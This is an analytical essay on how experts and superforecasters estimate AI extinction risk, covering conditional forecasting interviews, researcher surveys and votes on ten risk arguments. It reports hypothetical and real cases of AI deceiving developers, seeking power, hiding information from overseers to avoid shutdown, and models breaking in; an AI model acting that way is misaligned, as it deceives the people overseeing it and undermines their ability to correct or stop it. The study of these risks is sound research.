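### One interview

McCaslin and colleagues identify interviewees only by pairs of letters, and the interview with CX is a good example of their method. Interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained the diagram and mentioned a $1,000 prize for answers that led to one of the most valuable questions. The interviewee then estimated the probability of the final outcome, AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Next, the interviewer asked which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would raise this estimate the most. Interviewees suggested several events, and the interviewer read the list back so that they could pick one or combine a few.

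CX chose a "warning shot" in which AI shuts many people out of an important area of administration, for instance by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. The interviewer asked CX to re-estimate the probability of extinction assuming this had happened, added the new estimate to the diagram and moved on to 2050. For that date, CX named an event in which AI systems control so much of the physical world that people die, and the response is again inadequate. For 2070, CX's event was that no aligned AGI exists. Interviewers wanted a stronger sign of danger at each date, although they sometimes asked for reassuring events if a person's estimate was already very high.

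Apart from setting the 10% minimum, the researchers didn't ask how likely each event was. They later wrote that they should have, and their published script for future interviews includes the question.

### The rule that binds the numbers

The missing probability matters because today's estimate must equal the weighted average of the two later ones, as it had to in the adversarial collaboration. With U for extinction from AI by 2100 and C for the earlier event:

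P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Any three of the numbers therefore usually fix the fourth.

One superforecaster who later rated CX's 2030 event put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 0.5%. If it happened, this person's estimate would rise to 10%. The rule supplies the rest:

| | Chance | Risk of extinction in that case | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
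| The event happens by 2030 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| It doesn't | 99.5% | 0.0503% | 0.05% |
| Overall | 100% | | 0.1% |

This person gives the event a 1-in-200 chance of happening, and half of their estimated extinction risk comes from that case. If 2030 passes without the event, their estimate should fall by half.

The rule also limits how much an event can raise the estimate. P(U | C) can't exceed P(U) divided by P(C), so an event with a 10% chance can raise the estimate tenfold at most. This superforecaster's estimate could rise a hundredfold only because they put the event's probability far below the interviewers' minimum.

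### From 75 ideas to a ranking

The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to forecast carefully, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues of the researchers, who knew the concerned experts' views well, chose questions on the experts' behalf. Thirteen questions from the interviews went into longer surveys, where participants spent about 20 minutes on each question.

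The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, rated all thirteen questions, apart from a few missing answers. Eleven concerned experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, had less time, so each rated only three or six questions from a set that left out two of the thirteen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, measured as a share of the most each person could learn and then averaged across people. The table shows the highest-ranked questions for each period and two others on which the groups differed sharply.

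| Event | Chance: superforecasters | Chance: experts | Value: superforecasters | Value: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **By 2030** | | | | |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 37% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 39% | 25% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
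| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively | 32% | 66% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI buys goods and services autonomously on a large scale | 35% | 54% | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| **By 2050 or 2070** | | | | |
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the response barely helps | 6% | not asked | 6.34% | not asked |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 38% | 54% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
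| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 38% | 19% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 34% | 46% | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. The adversarial collaboration had found the same split, but this only weakly confirms it, because all eight superforecasters had also taken part in that project and the experts came from its list of candidates.

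The event described in the question about aligned AGI raised the experts' estimates by half on average and lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters pictured a world with no AGI at all, and so nothing to align. The two groups were partly disagreeing about capability, although the question was meant to be about alignment.

The experts also expected to learn little from the questions about 2030. For them, these questions had an average value of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for the later ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

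The averages also don't describe any possible person. For the top 2030 question, the superforecasters' average probability was 16%, and the event multiplied their estimates by 13.4 on average. Under the rule, someone who gives the event a 16% probability can multiply their estimate by at most 6.25. The 13.4 comes almost entirely from the superforecaster in the worked example. Without that person, the question's value to the group would have averaged about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

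### Joining the branches

Separate ratings aren't enough to build a combined tree, because one event can make another more likely. The researchers took four of the superforecasters' top questions, covering administrative exclusion, pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking, and listed all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The researchers averaged these estimates to make one tree.

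The tree starts from an overall risk of 0.94%. If extinction-level pathogens become feasible and AI causes mass deaths, the risk rises to 6.21%. The group gave that pair of events a 2.82% chance, so that branch contributes about 0.18 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%), nearly a fifth of the total. The risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 times if none did.

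The experts never rated the combinations, so the diagram that McCaslin and colleagues published for them is three separate forks side by side. One fork indicates that extinction is more than twice as likely if AI shuts people out by 2030 than if it doesn't. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting and reduce the risk. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's forecast would have fallen after a series of deadly accidents.

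### Comparison with the forecasting platforms

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Two of the popular questions scored 0.00%: whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, and whether AI will make a good film from a prompt.

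Platform users pick questions they find interesting or important in themselves, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, so we would expect a deliberate search for informative questions to do better. The comparison also favours the interviews because most of their questions had passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' quick ratings, while the platform questions were chosen for popularity. As a check, the researchers had included two questions drawn at random from those that both sets of filterers ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, and their average of 0.14% was barely above the popular questions' 0.12%. The result is better evidence for interviewing followed by careful selection than for interviewing alone.

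The interviews did cover neglected subjects. Alignment and harm from AI each made up 20% of the topic labels in the interview set, compared with 12% and 7% respectively on the platforms.

### The first answers

Only one of the 75 questions is dated 2026, and four more are dated 2027. A yes on the 2026 question requires two of three things: at least three review articles written entirely by AI in reasonably prominent journals, at least three commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which over 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they couldn't do their current work without AI. The longer surveys didn't include this question, so the only group estimates of how a yes should change the risk are the superforecasters' one-minute estimates. Across all the interviews, the named events multiplied people's estimates by 1.89 on average.

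Some later questions can resolve early, such as the one about developers disabling a power-seeking AI, which runs to 2050. It closely matches the adversarial collaboration's question, except that the system need only have cost $5 million, so the Hugging Face break-in bears on it in the same way. A yes should multiply the superforecasters' estimates by 2.4 on average and the experts' by 1.4, which would raise the experts' figure from 17% to about 24%. If 2050 arrives without such a case, the experts' figure should drop to about 10%. A yes would surprise few people, since twelve forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* put the chance at 70% in October 2024.

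The question about deception can be answered yes even more easily, because a leading developer only has to report publicly that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a small share of the model's answers as deceptive, which appears to be enough. On the survey's figures, a yes should have roughly tripled the superforecasters' average estimate and raised the experts' by only a tenth.

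Nobody yet knows whether people revise their estimates as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 answers are known. Estimates can also change for reasons outside the tree. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers thought that events in those months, or the exercise of working through the combinations, might explain the increases.

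### What interviewees think of

A tree can contain only what someone thought to mention, so it depends on who is interviewed. McCaslin and colleagues wanted experts with a mix of high and low risk estimates and long and short timelines, but they recruited through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added the three superforecasters for some balance. They say they were testing a method, which didn't require a representative sample.

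CX's results suggest that the list of top questions can depend heavily on a single interview. CX's 2030 event ranked first in its period for both groups. Among the later questions, CX's 2050 event ranked first for superforecasters, and the 2070 event ranked first for experts.

A shared list can also hide differences in how people structure the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's whole breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. The tree interviews produced such breakdowns, but the events in them were then rated separately in the surveys.

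### The cost of good questions

The interviews took about 24 hours. Writing the questions and collecting forecasts on them took much more work, and the experts were less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. The shortcuts were unreliable. Colleagues standing in for the experts predicted the experts' ratings of the 2030 questions badly, and the experts ranked one of the two questions drawn from the bottom half second for that period. The initial filter also removed the question about mass deaths, which got the superforecasters' highest score after the researchers restored it.

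McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions, and suggest that language models could do some of the work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have already used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later.

Finding informative questions is harder. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to write intermediate questions for 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as probabilities. They then measured how far the market moved when each answer became known. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment picked in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Real price movements are a stronger test than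 people's guesses about their own future opinions, but these questions resolved within 30 days, and no market can show how an answer should affect a forecast for 2100.

### Events that nobody can judge

Interviewees often named events that no one could score. One wanted to know whether the economy would be "getting crazy" by 2050. The question writers never finished 15 of the 75 questions, three because they were too similar to others.

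Precise wording can move a question away from the concern behind it. CX's warning shot became five alternatives with numerical thresholds, such as AI preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a democratic country's national election. The finished question omits the insufficient response that CX had specified. An AI that opens a bank account on its own and is then switched off would satisfy the power-seeking question, though this may be far from the conflict the question's author had in mind. Other questions rely on the judgment of a panel of experts or one person. For example, one question asks whether an AI with Carlsmith's APS properties exists by 2030, and the answer depends on whether Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that it does.

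The writers tried to anticipate false positives and false negatives, and could send drafts back to the interviewee. Small choices can still decide how useful a question is. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Dai and colleagues compared how informative two questions about police catching a suspect were about whether any jewels would be returned. One required an arrest or identification and scored 0.135 bits. The other also required charges and scored 0.002 bits. The charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted.

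### Estimates that don't fit together

One interviewee, HN, gave logically incoherent probabilities for all three events in the tree. The superforecasters also often gave incoherent answers at first, with P(C) and P(U | C) values whose product exceeded their estimate of total risk. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted them to revise, and the researchers followed up on any that remained.

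That check can make answers consistent, but they may still change over time. The one-minute ratings of the 2030 questions had a correlation of 0.03 with the ratings from the longer survey two months later. Every superforecaster who gave a quick rating to the question about deep-learning revenue scored it at zero, but it ranked second in the longer survey. The researchers had reworded a few questions between the two rounds, which explains some of the difference. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, though one person's very high score for the question about mass deaths dominated both rounds. McCaslin and colleagues accept that there is little evidence on how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, and advise readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

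The same problem appears in public forecasts of the top questions. In May 2026, when only two people had traded on it, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the risk of extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they didn't. It also put the risk at 13% if deep-learning revenue kept doubling and 5% if it didn't. The first pair implies an overall risk of at least 13%, and the second implies at most 13%. Both pairs can be right only if the shutdown is certain not to happen and the doubling is certain to continue.

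## Interviews and surveys that test one argument at a time

People who give contradictory probabilities may still know whether an argument convinces them. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Vael Gates, 2022) draws on conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. In each conversation, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the researcher said whether they thought particular arguments for worrying about advanced AI were valid. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. Most of the researchers worked at universities, and PhD students were the largest group.

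### Two arguments about an artificial chief executive

The interviewer first asked whether AI could ever replace people in every job, including chief executives and scientists, and if so, when. The interviewer then presented two arguments about an imaginary "CEO AI".

In the alignment argument, someone tells the CEO AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects, but nobody yet knows how to translate such wishes into something a machine can optimise. The researchers judged the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

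The other argument applied instrumental convergence to self-preservation. In the example, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans are failing because people shut it down. It needs their approval, but they want only a one-page memo, so it leaves out some information. Nobody has programmed it to want to survive. The researchers judged the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

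| Claim | People with a response | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will eventually be able to do every job | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Alignment argument | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The last two columns overlap because some people changed position as they talked. Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews together with Gates, counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that count, 58% accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the instrumental incentives argument. If she had counted only people who never rejected the argument, the figures would have been at most 39% and 44%. Among academics with a view on both arguments, 44% accepted both, and the share in industry was slightly lower.

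Gates found that people were rarely concerned unless they expected such capable AI to ever arrive. But most people who rejected at least one of the arguments also expected it, so doubts about capability can't explain most of the scepticism in these interviews. Those doubts may explain the views of the 21 people who said only that such AI would never arrive.

### What the objections were objecting to

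People who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that nobody would design an objective with such consequences. Others replied that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who gives either of these last two replies can accept that AI systems will fall short of their designers' intentions and reject only the words "and this is dangerous". A count of who accepted the argument doesn't distinguish this disagreement about how much harm will follow from a disagreement about what AI systems will do, such as the belief that developers will get the objective right.

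Researchers raised two main objections to the argument about instrumental incentives. Some said that developers wouldn't design a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, that created such incentives. Others relied on oversight by people or other AI systems. The CEO AI hid information in pursuit of an ordinary business goal, so anyone making the objection about loss functions would also have to explain how to specify a useful goal that being switched off doesn't obstruct.

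Neither argument covered misuse, but seventeen people said they were more worried about it than about misaligned AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

The counts are rough. One person did most of the coding, which meant labeling passages in the transcripts, and the interviewer helped and made occasional corrections. The coders could see who the participants were, and no second person checked every label. The interviewer also skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested or frustrated.

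The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The interviewer's example of recent progress was GPT-3, an earlier language model with some ability to write text, translate, code and do mathematics. People who said AI would never be able to do every job most often explained that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of the risks in existing systems. They would have more to examine now, after the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though people disagree about whether those incidents show misalignment or poor security.

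### From transcripts to a questionnaire

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies from 42 of the interview transcripts. Field then rewrote nine of them as survey statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and participants in ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the answers to seven of the nine statements:

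| Statement | Agree | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
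| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people and should be read with caution. All three groups lean towards thinking that self-preservation will emerge, and their averages differ by less than 0.4 points. They differ more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, where the safety researchers' average is about 1.5 points below those of the other groups. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that an AI might resist shutdown, but not that it would succeed.

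Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to have a drive for self-preservation and to think that researchers should be concerned. Views on when to build AGI follow the same pattern. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

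The clusters group statements whose answers correlate, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% said both. These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may think that is enough to be concerned about and still consider Hubinger's 10% an exaggeration. The 77% (78% in Field's abstract) is therefore a poor measure of how many experts accept the argument for existential risk.

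### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

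The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with these terms. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Among people who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

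Explaining the ideas would probably not remove much of the disagreement, because familiarity with them is only weakly related to people's views. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring it gives 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers, whatever the direction of causation.

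Even that 5% may be due largely to the safety researchers. Suppose a fraction f of a sample differs from everyone else by a standard deviations on one question and b on another, and that the two answers are unrelated within each group. The correlation in the whole sample will then have size f(1 − f)ab. The safety researchers were about 8% of the sample, and on whether the risks are overstated their average was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If we assume they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, the formula gives:

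0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.15

The safety researchers alone could produce about two-thirds of the correlation, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would better test Field's suggestion.

Causation could also run the other way, from concern to familiarity. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and some later join a fellowship in it. Those who find the first article unconvincing have little reason to read a second, so they may never come across the term "instrumental convergence". Both choices would make concern and familiarity correlate even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

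People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, at least 14% accepted one of its main predictions without being familiar with the term. Specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in some parts of machine learning.

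Gates's interviews come closer to a test because the interviewer explained the argument to everyone. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment beforehand. Roughly 53% of those who hadn't (30 people) accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 63% of those who had. Gates calls the relationship weak but fairly robust. Familiarity may matter, given the ten-point gap, but more than a third of the people who already knew about the field rejected the argument. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are a clearer counterexample, because they could list most of the other side's main arguments and their median forecast barely moved.

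Informed sceptics may also be missing from some surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one of AI Impacts' large surveys after reading the questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%. If people like Dietterich opted out of that survey too, it would understate how familiar sceptics are with the subject.

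### Whether a short reading or a long talk changes minds

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again. A passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem. An essay by Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies in general. An extract from *Situational Awareness*, by Carlsmith's reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a dramatic near future. The comparison passage was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

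Participants liked Russell's passage best, but none of the four passages clearly changed their views. Agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Some readers objected to extrapolating trends. One pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking indefinitely, following Moore's law, they would become smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test the effect of a longer course of reading.

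The interviews seem to have affected people more. Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-up had no comparison group, and a lasting effect need not mean greater concern. About 45% of the people who had accepted the alignment argument reported such an effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the unconvinced may have accepted the argument later, or may just have found the discussion interesting.

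Gates found almost nothing that predicted who would be affected. The exception was the answer to a question, asked near the end of some interviews, about whether the researcher had changed their mind on anything. Of the 58 people who answered, 24 (41%) said they had, and they were much more likely than the rest to report a lasting effect months later. The percentage for everyone interviewed is probably lower, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

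### Ten arguments put to a vote

The interviews and Field's survey mostly concerned one route to catastrophe, in which people can't control AI systems. Grace and Young (2024) covered a wider range of arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, written for AI Impacts. They gave the premises of each argument and some objections, and invited readers to vote on whether each argument was compelling.

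| Argument | Reasoning in brief | An objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AIs with goals that are bad for people become able enough to achieve them | The same reasoning seems to apply to corporations |
| Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass people | Elephants are cleverer than beetles but haven't dominated them |
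| Loss of control via inferiority | AIs decide better than people, so people hand over most decisions | People already use superior software without losing power to it |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may help people take part faster |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that others find catastrophic | So could anything else that gives people more power |
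| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies | Developing a weapon doesn't make its use likely |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work | People have long used biological products they didn't understand |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone involved | AI could affect competition in either direction |
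| Large impacts | Technologies with very large effects carry large risks | Electricity has large effects too |
| Expert opinion | Median experts often put the risk at 0.4% to 5% | They have no proven skill at such forecasts |

The pair also tested the arguments on about 570 members of the American public over four rounds. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave the probability again. In the main round of 500 participants, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average probability rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

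The arguments about human misuse of power, dangerous tools and speed raised people's estimates most, followed by those about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent. This fits Nielsen's view that many people find a rogue AI implausible. In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to go up.

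One text, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, but was rated the third most compelling. Some participants were probably judging whether the text made a good case for its own conclusion. So when people say an argument for the risk is compelling, they may be agreeing with something other than the risk.

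The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, perhaps because of the numbers in it. The median participant started at 11%, and learning that typical experts say 0.4% to 5% gives anyone above 5% a reason to become less worried. The argument also did badly among readers of the forum LessWrong, where one commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was surprised that it ranked as the least compelling. Others replied that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their own field, or that people who can assess the experts' reasons have little use for their conclusions. A superforecaster in the tournament had responded to Toby Ord's estimates in much the same way.

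### "Possible" and "likely"

A reader of the AI Impacts blog found the list useful but complained that it didn't separate whether existential catastrophe is possible from whether it is likely. The reader had assumed the votes were about whether it was likely, and had often voted no. But the argument from expert opinion mentions a risk of 5%, which makes catastrophe possible but not likely.

Suppose two readers both think there is a 10% chance that AI will help someone make a weapon that wipes out humanity. One thinks the question is whether this could happen and votes yes, while the other thinks it is whether this probably will happen and votes no. The poll will show a disagreement where there is none. It can also miss a real disagreement, since a reader who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 60% may both vote yes because they think the danger is possible.

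The arguments' conclusions differ in strength. The second species argument concludes that AI will dominate humans, so someone who considers this only a serious possibility should reject the conclusion as written. The argument from large impacts concludes only that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks, which someone could accept while putting the risk from AI at one in a million. If the agent argument gets fewer votes than the tools argument, readers may doubt that AIs will have harmful goals, or they may only be reacting to the word "will". Another AI Impacts reader doubted that any of the dangers were existential but thought each could cause some kind of harm, and it is unclear how someone with that view should vote on whether an argument is "compelling".

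One commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* proposed replacing the vote with a probability. Readers would choose how high each argument alone would raise their estimate of the risk, from 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90%, or say that it wouldn't change their estimate. This would separate "possible" from "likely", and two readers who both estimated 10% would give the same answer.

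The answers would still be hard to combine. Evidence multiplies the odds, so an argument that doubles them takes someone from 1% to about 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 99% to 99.5%. A reader who started at 1% and doubled the odds for each of the ten arguments would end up at 91%. That calculation assumes the arguments are independent, and Grace and Young note that they often aren't. For instance, the second species argument and the one about competent agents can describe the same takeover in different words, so a reader who doubled the odds for both could be counting it twice.

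## Surveys and expert panels that change the wording or the assumed pace of AI

Researchers can measure the effect of a question's wording by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has done this since 2016, in four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

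AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, aiming to reach researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio.hu. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

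The most quoted question sets no deadline and asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

The median doubled but the mean rose by only two points, so opinion may have changed less than the median suggests. Across all three versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen, probably to 5%, because most people answer in round numbers. The two surveys also reached partly different people.

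In the second version of the question, human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome. The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the first. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the first version, 10% for the second and 5% for the third. One person couldn't consistently give the first two answers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, but each respondent saw only one version. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, much as people gave causes of death more probability when researchers listed them separately.

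Every respondent also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to the worst category. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that some respondents wrote about harms other than extinction, so the figures for the worst category may include little probability of everyone dying.

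### Every task and every occupation

The largest wording effect concerns the first step of the argument, capability. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get the question in AI Impacts (2022) about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance:

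| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expected people to have such machines and leave them mostly unused for several generations.

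Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Only the version about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The version about occupations follows questions about when machines could replace people in particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may remind respondents of what makes a job hard to automate. People may also think a judge's job includes an authority that a list of tasks would leave out.

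The researchers' 50% point is 2042 on the wording about tasks and 2098 on the wording about occupations, and Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 falls exactly halfway between them. The same researchers would therefore appear to find his timelines premise likely on the first wording and unlikely on the second. His reviewers gave that premise probabilities from 10% to over 99%, and some of that spread could come from differences in how they pictured a system that outperforms the best humans.

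AI Impacts gives some people a probability and asks for the year, and gives others a year and asks for the probability. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. He found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations.

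### An argument put to AI researchers

Since the first survey, AI Impacts has also shown some respondents a passage by Stuart Russell, whose explanation of the alignment problem Field used in his reading experiment. Russell says the worry is about machines that make very good decisions, whether or not they are conscious. The goal people give such a machine may not match human values, which are hard to specify. The machine will also have reason to keep running and gain resources, because both help it achieve its goal. A machine that optimises a measure that leaves something out will often push that thing to an extreme, so people get what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

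Respondents then say whether this points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 39% of respondents in 2016 called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. By 2023 this had risen to 54%, and 57% thought the problem harder than others in AI, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on. A researcher might hold all three views because the systems still seem distant, or because a year's work on a hard problem achieves less.

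Russell's passage combines misaligned goals with instrumental convergence, which Gates's interviewer presented as separate arguments. A respondent who accepts the first and rejects the second must still give a single answer. The question about difficulty is closer to Carlsmith's third premise, but it compares alignment with other research problems, whereas he compares building an aligned system with building a flawed one that people would still want to use. Someone could think alignment is harder than computer vision and still expect developers to solve it before they sell anything dangerous.

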